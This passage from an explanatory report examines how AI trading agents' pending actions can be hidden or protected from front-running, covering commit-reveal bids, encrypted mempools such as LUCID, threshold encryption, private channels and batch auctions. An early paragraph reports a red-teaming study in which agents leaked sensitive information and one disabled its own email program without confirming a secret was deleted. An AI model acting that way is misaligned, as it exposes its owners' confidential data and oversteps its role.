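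The noise also raised the average final price from 89.0% to 90.8% of the budget, so a buyer with a budget of $3,000 would pay about $54 more. Rani reports this as a slight improvement, although it is worse for the buyer. The study doesn't measure how much a buyer would lose to a seller that knew its budget, so it can't show whether the protection is worth the extra money.

Language-model agents can also mishandle information they are supposed to protect. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. The agents had email accounts, chat access and persistent memory, and some disclosed sensitive information. In a dispute about confidentiality, one agent disabled its own email program without properly checking that it had deleted the secret. The agents also resisted some attempts to manipulate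 them. The paper reports selected cases, not a measured failure rate, and none involved negotiating a price. Still, the cases suggest that instructing an agent to keep a secret does not reliably stop it from telling others. The instruction also offers no protection against what the agent's bids reveal.

### Whether AI agents are easier targets than older bots

Ye and colleagues argue that AI agents are unusually exposed because they follow almost fixed rules, whereas human traders act on emotion, at irregular times and in inconsistent amounts. They compare agents with people rather than with older bots. A fixed-rule bot that never randomises is completely predictable to anyone who knows its rule and its inputs, so a language-model agent can't be more predictable. The simulation behind the argument also used a fixed-rule trader, so its results apply at least as well to older bots.

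One game in Foster's data allows a direct comparison with people. When the prize for Top was eight times the base amount, the models chose Top about as often as the human subjects of an earlier experiment, 96% of whom chose it. Two people picked at random from that group would agree about 92% of the time, close to the rate for two copies of a model, so the models' bias in that game is not unusual. It may be unusual, though, that an observer can question a copy of a model thousands of times before meeting the agent it wants to exploit. Nobody has yet measured how much that practice is worth in a market.

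Conversation gives language-model agents a new way to leak information. An ordinary trading bot can't mention its owner's deadline in a chat, but the disclosure rates in *MAGPIE* show that a language-model agent can reveal such facts. Its owner isn't necessarily worse off than with a fixed-rule negotiator, since Rani's programs revealed their budgets without any conversation.

Broader warnings are mainly inferences from how the systems work. Alqithami infers the danger to agents from the known behaviour of public mempools. Mao and colleagues label three of their twelve attack routes as more speculative because few works directly support them.

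It is also unclear how many AI agents trade on their own. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, examined ten prominent projects that advertise AI-driven cryptocurrency investment. Only three actively traded pooled funds, and the researchers couldn't verify for any of the three that software rather than a person had started the trades. Two of the researchers work for the investment firm Pantera Capital. The team behind ElizaOS, a popular framework for trading agents, told the researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. An observer could still learn the habits of a wallet that a person controls by hand, but that would be little evidence of how predictable AI agents are.

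## The case for hiding pending actions

An observer that can't read a pending action has to guess what it is. Engineers have designed several ways to keep an action unreadable until its place in the queue is fixed and observers can no longer get ahead of it. Most of this work concerns Ethereum, and the evidence is mainly design documents and arguments between engineers, with few measurements and no tests on language-model agents.

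### The argument for an encrypted mempool

*EIP-8184* (Elowsson, Florentine and Ma, 2026) proposes a change to Ethereum called LUCID, which would let users send encrypted transactions through the public mempool. According to the proposal, many traders have responded to bots by using private channels to reach block builders. These traders have to trust the companies that run the channels, and the builders with the best private connections gain an advantage over the rest. A companion post, *Hegota Headliner* (Elowsson, Ma and Florentine), reports that one builder had captured half of the market and that validators who don't take part in MEV often couldn't find enough public transactions to fill a block to its target size.

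They argue that with an encrypted mempool, users would "no longer need to choose between MEV protection and trustless access to blockspace". "Trustless" means a user doesn't depend on the honesty of any particular company. Encryption would also help against censorship. Under a separate proposal called FOCIL, committees of validators could force a builder to include transactions it had ignored. But the validators would have to publish those transactions first, and bots could then exploit any large trade among them. If the trade were encrypted, validators could force its inclusion without exposing it.

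The developers of Shutter, an encryption system for blockchains, joined the *Hegota Headliner* discussion in support. They said harmful MEV, censorship and centralisation had cost users billions of dollars. Measured losses from sandwich attacks on Ethereum are far smaller, roughly $17 million to $60 million a year. Those figures exclude other harms and would probably be higher if most trading hadn't already moved to private channels. The argument about concentrated power is therefore stronger than the one about traders' remaining losses.

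### A sealed bid

The simplest way to hide an action is commit-reveal, in which an agent first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint that conceals the action, then later publishes the action itself. Suppose a rental company auctions its last van. Agents must commit to their bids by noon, and the highest bidder pays what it bid.

1. The mover's agent decides to bid £180 and generates a random number about 77 digits long.
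2. It feeds the bid and the number into a hash function, a program that turns any input into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint or find a different input that produces it. The agent publishes the fingerprint before noon.
3. After noon, the agent publishes the bid and the random number. Anyone can run the hash function on them and check that the fingerprint matches.

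The random number prevents rivals from working out the bid before noon. Without it, a rival could compute the fingerprint of every whole-pound bid from £1 to £1,000 and find the matching one almost instantly. After noon, rivals can't outbid the bidder because the deadline has passed.

However, a bidder can refuse to open a commitment. A rival could commit to two bids, £150 and £250, and wait for the others to open theirs. If the highest of those is £140, the rival opens only its £150 bid and saves £100. The company can discourage this by taking a deposit with each commitment and keeping it if the bidder doesn't open. Here, a deposit above £100 would be enough. But the company doesn't know in advance how much a bidder might save, so it may have to demand a deposit as large as the highest plausible bid.

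### How LUCID would seal a trade

LUCID is essentially a commit-reveal scheme, according to *A Criticism of LUCID and Encryption-Scheme-Agnostic Encrypted Mempool Designs*, which Gottfried Herold, a cryptographer at the Ethereum Foundation, posted in June 2026. It would work as follows:

1. The sender encrypts a transaction and broadcasts it with a readable ticket, which pays the fees and contains a fingerprint of the decryption key.
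2. A builder commits to a list of sealed transactions, ranked by the fee each sender offers for an early position. The network fixes this list in a block.
3. The sender, or someone the sender has chosen, publishes the key. A committee of validators votes on which keys arrived in time.
4. The next block begins with the decrypted transactions, in the order already fixed.

Because the encrypted transaction travels ahead of time, only a 32-byte key has to cross the network in the few seconds before the next block. This delays the trade by one block, or about twelve seconds. The sender also pays for all the computation the ticket reserves, even if the trade uses less. One commenter, dataalways, objected that wallets often reserve far more than they need. Elowsson and colleagues conceded that the rule might be too strict and suggested refunding part of the charge.

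### Guessing what is in the envelope

According to Herold, the design's biggest weakness is that a sender can withhold the key. An attacker that thinks a sealed transaction is probably a large purchase of ETH can place its own sealed purchase just ahead and wait for the other sender to reveal. If the guess was right, the attacker reveals its purchase too and profits from the price rise, having front-run a trade it couldn't read. If the guess was wrong, it keeps its key secret and its purchase never happens.

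An attacker can choose the size of its purchase after the reveal. If it has placed three sealed purchases of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 USDC ahead of the victim, it can open any combination of them, so its total can be any multiple of 1,000 USDC from 0 to 7,000.

LUCID makes this expensive by taking a deposit of 128 times the fee for an early position. A sender who reveals gets the rest of the deposit back, and one who doesn't loses all of it. Because LUCID ranks transactions by this fee, an attacker that wants to go first must risk at least as much as its victim.

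If the attacker's guess is right with probability *p*, a successful attack earns *G*, and the deposit is *D*, the attack makes money on average when *pG* exceeds (1 − *p*)*D*. To prevent this, the deposit must be at least *pG* / (1 − *p*). The table applies this formula to an attack that earns $170, about the profit of the bot that sandwiched the 20,000 USDC order in the earlier example. The attacker's other costs are not included.

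| Chance that the attacker guesses right | Deposit the sender needs | Fee the sender pays |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $73 | $0.57 |
| 60% | $255 | $2 |
| 90% | $1,530 | $12 |
| 99% | $16,830 | $131 |

Sealing a trade costs little when the agent is hard to predict, but an agent that makes the same trade every morning would pay nearly as much to seal it as it would lose to the attack. Herold points out that honest senders can't easily estimate how much an attacker knows, so they won't know how large a deposit they need.

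A sender can also limit how many sealed transactions may go ahead of its own. That works less well when the mempool is busy, because other traders have reasons to compete for the early positions. For example, a trader could commit to buying ETH on a blockchain exchange and decide a few seconds later whether to reveal the order, depending on how the price moved on an ordinary exchange. Herold doesn't consider this bad for the market, since it brings new prices to the blockchain sooner and the forfeited fees are destroyed. But it would use up space and raise fees for everyone else. Sealed transactions can take up at most an eighth of a block's capacity, so speculative commitments could crowd out the traders LUCID is meant to protect.

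The builder of the next block may also be able to choose whether to include a transaction. The builder has to include it if most of the committee saw the key in time, and leave it out if most didn't. But if 45% of the members vote each way and the remaining 10% send contradictory votes, the builder can do either. A committee member who expects to build the next block could profit from creating such a split.

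### Dividing the key among several holders

If other people can decrypt the transaction, the sender can no longer withhold its contents. In *threshold encryption*, a group of key holders can decrypt the transaction only if enough of them cooperate, and honest holders wait until the order of transactions is fixed.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and the sender wants to divide it among three holders so that any two can recover it. The sender picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each holder one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can work out the line, and therefore the key, from their points. One holder alone can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key.

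Threshold encryption replaces trust in one party with trust that most of the group is honest. If a hundred validators hold shares of the decryption key and decryption takes 67 of them, then 67 colluding validators could read every trade early, and 34 absent ones could prevent any trade from being decrypted. Raising the threshold makes collusion harder but also means that fewer absences can block decryption.

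*EIP-8105* (Luhn, 2025) proposes an encrypted mempool in which users choose among competing key providers, such as a threshold group or a secure computer. If a provider fails to publish a key, the transaction doesn't execute but the user still pays the fee. The user must also trust the providers for the encrypted transactions ahead of theirs in the block, because any of them could look at the keys for later transactions before deciding whether to publish its own. A commenter in *Universal Enshrined Encrypted Mempool EIP*, a discussion of the proposal, notes that a provider could use this to open a trade only if the price had moved in its favour.

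Luhn also describes a way to trick a careless provider. An attacker sees a sealed trade in the mempool, creates another transaction that uses the same key, and gets it into an earlier block. The provider then publishes the key, which exposes the original trade while it is still pending. Providers can prevent this by tying each key to the address of the user who requested it.

No known threshold scheme is yet suitable for building into Ethereum itself. According to Elowsson and colleagues, such a scheme would have to work at Ethereum's scale without a trusted setup, keep keys and messages small, let key holders decrypt without exchanging messages, and have a credible path to resisting quantum computers. In the *EIP-8184* discussion thread, a commenter suggests dividing LUCID's existing key among a committee and encrypting each share separately with quantum-resistant methods. The data would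 grow with the committee's size, and the commenter gives no test results.

### Encryption that takes time to undo

With delay encryption, the sender locks the transaction in a puzzle that takes a known number of calculation steps to solve, such as squaring a number repeatedly. Each step needs the result of the one before, so adding more computers doesn't speed it up. Anyone can solve the puzzle eventually, so the sender can't prevent the transaction from opening, and nobody has to keep a key secret.

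This method is hard to use because some computers are faster than others. If an ordinary machine needs ten seconds to reveal a transaction and a specialised chip needs one, the network has to fix the order of transactions within the first second. Everyone with an ordinary machine then waits another nine seconds to learn what the transaction does. Ethereum has only twelve seconds per block, and Herold concludes that the gap between fast and slow machines essentially rules the method out.

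A prototype called nexeth, which its developer describes in the *EIP-8105* discussion thread, gets a similar effect without a puzzle. It locks a message until drand, a public service, publishes a digital signature for a chosen moment. Several independent organisations produce the signature together, so users again have to trust a group not to release it early.

nexeth relies on an elliptic curve called BLS12-381, a mathematical structure that many blockchain systems use for signatures. In December 2026, reports that AI systems had found new attacks on cryptography alarmed blockchain developers. According to The Block's *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (2026), the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake thinks this curve is especially exposed, though he calls his view a speculative guess. Even if he is right, a sealed trade has to stay secret for only a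 few seconds, so an attack that took days to break a single-use key would come too late. A group's long-lived key would be a much better target, because breaking it once could expose every later trade.

### Private channels to block builders

A private channel is the easiest protection to use because it requires no change to Ethereum. The wallet sends its transaction to a builder, or to a service that works with builders, instead of broadcasting it to neighbouring nodes. Outside bots can't read the transaction before it takes effect, but the service and the builders can.

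The sender may have to wait longer. If it uses only one builder and that builder wins half of all blocks, the average wait is two blocks, or about 24 seconds. Adding more builders shortens the wait but lets more companies read the trade.

Most traders seem to accept these terms, since 95% of exchange volume is already routed privately. That figure measures only trading volume, so the share of all transactions routed privately may be different.

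In the *Hegota Headliner* discussion, dataalways argued that wallets won't give up private channels for LUCID. Besides protection from front-running, wallets want fast inclusion, good prices and refunds, and dataalways expected LUCID to make all three worse. Some private services run order flow auctions, in which they sell the right to trade on a pending order and return part of the proceeds to the user. Under LUCID, that money would go to validators instead. Elowsson and colleagues replied that these services could submit their own sealed transactions through LUCID and keep paying refunds. Shutter's developers added that an encrypted mempool would be valuable even if few people used it, as a fallback for anyone builders refuse to serve.

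Private channels can also use encryption. One commenter in *Universal Enshrined Encrypted Mempool EIP* suggested splitting each key between the builder and the relay, which passes blocks from builders to validators. The builder could no longer read trades early, but users would still have to trust the relay.

### Secure hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. To use one for trading, an operator loads a program that collects and matches orders. The chip generates a key pair and signs a statement identifying the program it is running. Users check the statement and encrypt their orders with the public key. The program decrypts the orders, decides their sequence and releases only the results, so even the operator doesn't see pending trades.

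The chip can also act as a key holder for an encrypted mempool. In Herold's example, the chip decrypts nothing until it receives a timestamp signed by a majority of validators. This is fast and removes the sender's option to withhold, but he calls such hardware's security record questionable. A flaw in one widely used chip could expose every order that depends on it, and users might not notice.

An owner could also run the agent itself inside secure hardware, to hide its plans from the cloud company that hosts it. But this doesn't hide the agent's requests from whoever receives them. If the agent calls a language model on another company's server, that company can normally read everything the agent sends.

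### What remains visible

Observers can still see some information about a sealed transaction. In LUCID, they can see the address that pays for the ticket, the fee, the size, the time of sending and the amount of computation reserved, which can help them distinguish a simple payment from a complicated trade. *h is for hardness*, a set of developers' opinions on Ethereum proposals, reports that every encrypted mempool its contributors know of leaks a substantial amount of such information.

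Herold considers a visible sender fatal, because an attacker that knows who is trading can often guess the trade. This could move a well-known agent from the 60% row of the table to the 99% row. LUCID lets the sender buy the ticket from an unrelated address, but the sender must first fund that address without leaving a trail. Herold suggests using a privacy pool, which mixes many people's deposits, and waiting before making the trade. The sender could also pay an intermediary to send the transaction, but the intermediary could sell the sender's identity. Herold doubts that ordinary users could manage these settings and expects their wallets to choose for them, not always in the users' interest.

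A trade can also become readable without taking effect if the key arrives too late or the network abandons the block that contained the sealed transaction. Both proposals include checks to stop an attacker from reusing the exposed transaction, but observers still learn what the sender wants. The sender can then only give up or try again with observers knowing the intended trade.

Once a trade executes, others can back-run it as before. Its contents also become part of the public record, which observers use to learn an agent's habits. Luhn says his proposal isn't meant to provide lasting privacy.

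### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

Supporters wanted an encrypted mempool to be a main feature of Hegotá, an Ethereum upgrade planned for 2027. In *Hegotá Headliner Proposal*, the team behind EIP-8105 dropped its own bid and backed LUCID. Shutter then led a campaign for LUCID with the encryption companies Fairblock and Nillion, according to EtherWorld's *Ethereum Coalition Pushes for Encrypted Mempool in Upcoming Hardfork*. *h is for hardness* opposed the idea, calling the design immature and asking for another six to twelve months of discussion and prototypes.

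The campaign didn't succeed. The Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) graded 62 proposals for Hegotá in September, and neither encrypted mempool was among them. By November, neither was on the official list of proposed, considered and declined changes, *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025).

LUCID had another setback on 3 December, when the developers of FOCIL withdrew it from the upgrade. LUCID depends on FOCIL to force builders to include sealed transactions. Julian Ma, who worked on both, told The Block (*‘Big comms failure’*, 2026) that the withdrawal would free developers to prepare for quantum computers and AI-driven attacks. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), an AI-generated news report, says that all six teams that write Ethereum's transaction-processing software supported the decision and that formal approval was due the following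 week.

Work on LUCID continues in meetings every two weeks. Participants have spent much of 2026 looking for a way to stop senders from withholding keys, but by November they had found no convincing design, according to the *EIP-8184* thread. The main obstacle is the lack of suitable quantum-resistant cryptography.

Luhn points to Gnosis Chain, a smaller blockchain, where an encrypted mempool already runs as an add-on rather than as part of the network's rules. He doesn't report how many people use it or whether it has reduced their losses. Without such figures, the case for encrypted mempools depends on reasoning about how they should work.

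### Booking, bidding and negotiating outside a blockchain

Agents can use some of these methods with ordinary software. The mover's agent could bypass the exchange and write to the rental company over an encrypted connection, but it would then have to find and contact each company itself.

An exchange could instead accept sealed requests, rank them by time of arrival, and open them only afterwards. The reseller might respond by sending sealed requests for every van in town and opening only the profitable ones, so the exchange would need deposits here too.

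Sealed-bid auctions are the easiest case, since they need only a reliable deadline, a hash function and a way to hold deposits. A language-model agent would have to store the random number hashed with its bid carefully. If it lost the number, it couldn't open its bid and would forfeit the deposit. If it disclosed the number in a chat, a rival could find the bid by trying every plausible price. Having a conventional program seal and open the bids would be safer.

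Negotiation is harder to protect because the other side has to read each offer. Encryption keeps outsiders from listening, but it doesn't prevent a seller from inferring a buyer's budget from its bids. A program running on secure hardware could help by comparing the two sides' limits in private. Suppose a buyer would pay up to £220, a seller would accept £140, and the program sets the price halfway between, at £180. Neither side sees the other's limit before the deal, but afterwards the seller can work out that the buyer would have paid £220 and use that the next time they meet. Each side also has a reason to misstate its limit to get a better price.

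A partial solution for small payments is already in use. Mao and colleagues describe the Machine Payments Protocol, which the payment company Stripe developed with the blockchain Tempo. An agent can set aside money once and then pay for services with signed vouchers that aren't individually recorded on the blockchain. An outsider watching the ledger therefore can't see each purchase as it happens, although the seller can.

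For the larger decisions, nobody seems to have published a trial in which language-model agents used sealed bookings, sealed bids or private matching of limits in a working market.

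## The case for removing or selling the advantage of acting first

An observer that can read a pending action profits only if it can act first. Some economists would change the rules of trading so that arriving slightly earlier earns nothing. Many blockchain developers expect someone to profit from a visible order whatever the rules are, so they would auction the opportunity and pay most of the proceeds to the order's owner. Services on Ethereum already run such auctions. The best measurements of the value of speed come from a stock exchange, while the evidence for language-model agents comes from simulated marketplaces.

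### The race to hit an outdated quote

Suppose a dealer on a stock exchange offers to sell 1,000 shares at $10.01, and then news makes them worth $10.05. The dealer sends a message to cancel the offer at the same moment as other fast firms send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so if a buy order arrives before the cancellation, the buyer makes $40 at the dealer's expense. Traders call this *sniping*. If the dealer is racing four equally fast firms, it cancels in time only once in five races on average.

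Sniping resembles front-running because the buyers profit by overtaking a pending action, the dealer's cancellation. But they respond to public news rather than exploiting knowledge of the cancellation. A rule that makes a tiny lead worthless would work against both practices. The two can also overlap, as when fast firms see part of a fund's order execute and race the rest of it to other exchanges.

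Dealers pass the cost on to investors through the spread, the gap between the price at which a dealer buys and the price at which it sells. Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, a lecture on his research, gives a condition for the size of this gap. In a simplified version, investors make *n* one-share trades an hour, the share's value jumps *m* times an hour by an amount *J*, and the spread *s* satisfies

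*n* × *s*/2 = *m* × (*J* − *s*/2).

The left side is the dealer's income from investors, and the right side is the total prize for sniping. The full prize counts as a cost to the dealer, even though it sometimes cancels in time, because posting a quote means giving up the chance to snipe someone else. With 100 trades and 10 four-cent jumps per hour, *s*/2 is about 0.36 cents. Investors pay that much on every share even though the model has no other trading costs and nobody has secret information.

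Firms then spend the profit from acting first on becoming faster. Budish gives the example of Spread Networks, which in 2010 invested $300 million in a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 to 13 milliseconds. Faster links soon made it obsolete.

### How often firms race, and what it costs

Ordinary market data include trades and changes to the list of offers, but not the orders that arrived too late. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) identified these late orders using every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies' shares over nine weeks in autumn 2015. A failed attempt to buy or cancel, close in time to a successful one, indicates a race.

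The average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most commonly beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winning message had reached the exchange after the losing one, because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. Races made up 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them.

A typical race was worth only about £2. Together, the profits came to 0.0042% of all trading volume, or 42 cents on a $10,000 trade. Sandwich bots took a similar share, 0.0037% of volume, on Ethereum's exchanges in early 2026, according to the corrected dashboard figures. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce investors' cost of trading, as measured by the spread, by 17%. They also estimate, extrapolating from the London results, that about $5 billion a year is at stake in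 stock markets worldwide.

The trading firms dispute this. FIA EPTA (2020), an association of 28 European firms that trade with their own money, responded to an earlier version of the study in *FCA Occasional Paper "Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'"*. It points out that the dealer never tried to cancel in most of the races. Counting only the races in which the dealer did try would leave about 30%. After further adjustments, the association estimates the profits at £13.5 million a year for the whole UK market, compared with £60 million using the study's method.

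A dealer that doesn't cancel may be content with the trade, as the association suggests, or it may be too slow. The London data lend some support to the second explanation. Firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the offers that racers took but did only 20% of the taking, so slower firms were often on the losing side. The association has a stronger case against the $5 billion figure, which is extrapolated from an exchange that handles about 2.6% of the world's electronic share trading. The data are also old. London has since changed its systems so that the parties to a trade no longer learn of it before everyone else, which probably eliminated some races.

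### Trading in batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose to replace continuous trading with frequent *batch auctions*. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at one price. Suppose these orders arrive during one interval:

| Trader | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Buy 300 at $10.05 or less | Buys 300 |
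| Ben | Buy 200 at $10.03 or less | Buys 100 |
| Cara | Buy 200 at $10.03 or less | Buys 100 |
| Dev | Sell 200 at $9.99 or more | Sells 200 |
| Ella | Sell 300 at $10.02 or more | Sells 300 |
| Finn | Sell 300 at $10.04 or more | Sells nothing |

At $10.02, the buyers want 700 shares but the sellers offer only 500. At $10.04, the sellers offer 800 and only Ann still wants to buy. The price settles at $10.03, where Ben and Cara don't mind whether they trade. Ann, Dev and Ella trade in full, and Ben and Cara share the remaining 200 shares. Ben's order may have arrived a millisecond before Cara's, but the exchange treats all orders in the interval as simultaneous, so he gets no priority over her.

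The same rule protects the dealer with the outdated quote. Its cancellation counts if it arrives before the interval ends, even if fifty orders to buy arrived earlier. Speed matters only when news comes too late in the interval for slow firms to respond but not too late for fast ones. If the fast firms are 1 millisecond faster and the interval lasts 100 milliseconds, that happens for 1% of news. Even then, the fast firms have to outbid one another for the dealer's shares, which pushes the price towards $10.05 and gives the dealer most of the gain.

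A sandwich attack inside a single batch makes no profit, because the attacker would buy and sell at the same price. But an observer can still profit from knowing other traders' orders. If it expects a large purchase, it can buy in one batch and sell in the next. In a batch with one buyer and one seller, a seller that knows the buyer will pay up to $10.05 can ask for exactly that. Batches therefore work best when they attract many traders and keep orders sealed until the interval ends.

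The batch interval also has to suit the slowest participants. A tenth of a second is long enough for fixed-rule bots but too short to help language-model agents that take seconds to respond. If some agents respond in half a second and others in ten, speed would still decide about 16% of cases in a one-minute batch and 1.6% in a ten-minute one. But ten minutes would be a long wait for an agent trying to sell a falling asset. Even for stock markets, Budish describes the best interval as an open research question.

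Processing requests in a batch would remove the reseller's head start on the last van in town, but the exchange would still have to decide who gets the van. If it drew lots at the fixed price of £140, the reseller could improve its chances by sending fifty requests under different names. If it took bids, the mover could outbid the reseller, but she might have to pay well above £140. It wouldn't help her that the extra money went to the rental company instead of the reseller.

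Stock exchanges already batch orders at the end of the day, and FIA EPTA reports that these closing auctions handled about a quarter of daily volume in 2019. But exchanges have little reason to extend them to the whole day. According to Budish, US exchanges charge only about a hundredth of a cent per share for trading but earn more than $1 billion a year by selling fast connections and data. In a model he developed with two co-authors, an exchange that adopted batch auctions alone would win customers and make money. Once rivals copied it, competition would drive its profits to zero, and nobody could sell speed any more. Exchanges that foresee this may all keep their current design. Budish suggests that a regulator could start the change by giving one exchange enough of an incentive to adopt batch auctions.

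### Batches on a blockchain

Some blockchain trading services already group orders into batches. One is CoW Swap, which handled the $50 million order in March 2026. Its solvers match opposite orders within each batch and trade the rest in public pools.

In this example, the pool again holds 1,000,000 USDC and 500 ETH and charges no fee. An agent wants to spend 20,000 USDC on ETH, and another trader in the same batch wants to sell 6 ETH. The solver can settle both orders at about 2,016 USDC per ETH. The agent receives 9.92 ETH instead of the 9.80 it would get from the pool alone, and only 7,905 USDC of its money goes to the pool.

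An observer can exploit that last part of the trade like any other pool transaction. If it passes through the public mempool with a slippage limit of 1%, a bot can take about 80 USDC from it, compared with 204 from the agent's full order. The batch's protection therefore depends on finding traders who want the opposite trade. An agent that buys an obscure token will often be alone in its batch, so its whole order goes to the pool, and the solver has to send it privately to keep bots away.

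### Ordering by time of receipt

A simpler rule would be to execute transactions in the order they arrive. With one honest operator and one clock, this prevents anyone from paying to overtake, but they can still overtake by being faster. Suppose an agent in Sydney sends a trade to an operator in Frankfurt, and the trade takes 150 milliseconds to arrive. An observer near the agent reads the trade, needs 10 milliseconds to respond, and has a private line to Frankfurt that takes 120 milliseconds. The observer's trade arrives 20 milliseconds before the agent's, and an operator that follows the rule perfectly will execute it first.

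On a blockchain with many nodes, there may be no single order of arrival to follow. Each node receives transactions at slightly different times, depending on where the senders are. The network could let the nodes vote on which of two transactions came first, but the majority's answers can contradict one another. Suppose three nodes receive transactions A, B and C as follows:

| Node | First | Second | Third |
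|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | A | B | C |
| London | B | C | A |
| New York | C | A | B |

Two of the three nodes received A before B (Tokyo and New York), two received B before C (Tokyo and London), and two received C before A (London and New York). No single order can satisfy all three majorities, even though every node reported honestly. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox and have known about it since the eighteenth century.

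The network can treat the three transactions as a tie and execute them as a small batch, or order them by another rule, such as a random draw. A random draw gives an attacker a chance of going first, and the attacker can improve that chance by submitting many copies of its transaction. An attacker can also create a cycle that pulls a victim's transaction into the tie by sending its own transactions to different nodes at carefully chosen moments.

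Ordering by arrival also encourages the same spending on speed that Budish, Cramton and Shim wanted to end. Some networks sell priority instead. Arbitrum auctions positions in its queue through a system called TimeBoost, and Wen and colleagues describe trading firms hurrying to adapt their bots to it.

### The argument for selling the advantage

Neither encryption nor batching prevents back-running, because a large trade still leaves the pool's price out of line with other markets. Closing that gap also helps the next trader, who gets a price closer to the market's. From Ethereum's change of validation system in 2022 to October 2023, trades that exploit price gaps across several transactions or markets accounted for $132 billion, nearly 30% of the volume on Ethereum's exchanges, according to the survey *The Evolution of Maximal Extractable Value* (2026).

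If someone will collect this money anyway, the way they compete for it affects where it goes. Firms that compete on speed spend it on cables and hardware. Bots that compete on fees pay it to block builders and validators. An order flow auction, such as MEV-Share, which Flashbots proposed in 2023, returns part of it to the order's owner. Wen and colleagues report that researchers have put substantial effort into preventing extraction, while the Ethereum community prefers to make it efficient, open and decentralised.

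MEV Blocker, which also launched in 2023, lets any bot bid. *Private MEV Protection RPCs* (2025), a comparison of private channels, describes how it works. In the pool above, the agent's purchase of 20,000 USDC worth of ETH raises the price from 2,000 to about 2,081. A back-running bot could buy 9.804 ETH elsewhere at 2,000, sell it to the pool for 20,000 USDC, and make 392 USDC before costs. The auction would then proceed as follows:

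1. The agent sends its trade to MEV Blocker's private queue. Bots can study the trade there, but they don't receive the agent's signature, so they can't put the trade into a block themselves.
2. Three bots offer 300, 340 and 360 USDC for the right to trade immediately after the agent. Each attaches its own trade to the agent's in a bundle.
3. MEV Blocker restores the signature and passes the bundles to block builders. A builder chooses the bundle that gives the agent the highest refund.
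4. The builder pays the agent 90% of the value of the back-run. If that means 90% of the winning bid, the agent receives 324 USDC, the builder keeps 36, and the winning bot makes 32 before its costs.

The bot's profit of 392 USDC equals the agent's loss from price impact, so the refund returns about 83% of that loss. But an agent that could have bought all its ETH elsewhere at 2,000 would have avoided the loss, so agents still benefit from looking for the best price, even with a refund.

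### Who keeps the money

MEV Blocker's rule of refunding 90% of a bot's bid doesn't guarantee a large refund. If only one bot wants the order, it can bid 10 USDC, and the agent will get 9. Competition among bots therefore matters more than the percentage. MEV Blocker takes no part of the refund. Builders pay it a fee for each block they win, based on the average value of its transactions in the previous month. It shares part of that income with the wallets and other services that send it orders.

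There seems to be no independent total of the refunds traders received in 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear how much of the extracted value auctions return to them. In the March 2026 swap, the block builder received most of the extracted value.

The format of an auction also affects who keeps the money. According to *Open vs. Sealed* (2026), Ethereum's block builders compete in an open auction with rising bids, while the Polygon blockchain has adopted sealed bids for individual trading opportunities, with the winner paying its own bid. Suppose the right to follow a trade is worth 392 USDC to one bot and 350 to its closest rival. In an open auction, the first bot can win by bidding just above 350. In a sealed one, it has to guess what its rival will bid, so it might pay 370, or bid too little and lose. An open bid is itself a pending action that rivals can read, so a fast bidder can wait until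 the last moment and beat it by a dollar.

Auctions can also make large firms larger. *Analysis of the Order Flow Auction under Proposer-Builder Separation on Blockchain* (2025) models two firms that bid for users' orders and then use those orders to compete to build the next block. If one firm can extract twice as much value from an order as the other, it earns more than four times as much on average. The two auctions reinforce each other, because a firm that wins good orders can also bid more for the block. The stronger firm pays less than twice what the weaker one pays for orders, so users receive only part of the extra value it extracts. These results come from a model with two bidders, but Flashbots has also published a warning, cited in *Shapley Value-based Approach for Redistributing Revenue of Matchmaking of Private Transactions* (2025), that order flow auctions could centralise the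 market.

As an alternative, that paper proposes dividing the proceeds by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that pays each participant the average amount it adds when everyone joins in a random order. Suppose a user's trade yields $90 when combined with either of two equally good bots, and neither the trade nor the bots earn anything alone. The user adds $90 unless she joins first, so she gets two thirds, or $60, and each bot gets $15. In an auction between the same two bots, competition could push the price close to $90. The formula would suit markets where there are too few bidders for real competition or where the bidders collude.

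### When a sale can't compensate the owner

Some critics object that auctions make exploitation a normal part of the market. Whether an auction harms the agent's owner depends on what the winning bidder buys. MEV Blocker sells only the right to trade after the user, which leaves the user's price unchanged. If a service instead sold the right to sandwich the agent's 20,000 USDC order, the attacker would take about 204 USDC from the agent and wouldn't bid more than that. With a 90% refund, the agent would recover at most 184 USDC of its loss.

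In the van example, the reseller can make £60 by booking the van first, so it would pay up to £60 to see the mover's request. If the booking exchange sold it that right and passed on 90% of the price to her, she would pay £200 for the van and get at most £54 back, leaving her at least £6 worse off than if the exchange hadn't sold the right. An auction can benefit her only if the winner offers something she wants, such as a discount when several rental companies bid for her business.

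A wallet or booking service that earns money from these sales also has less reason to keep orders private or find the best price. A badly routed trade moves the price more, which makes the right to follow it more valuable. The agent's owner would need to compare the price after the refund with the price on another route, and few people are likely to do that for every purchase.

### Marketplaces that reward the first reply

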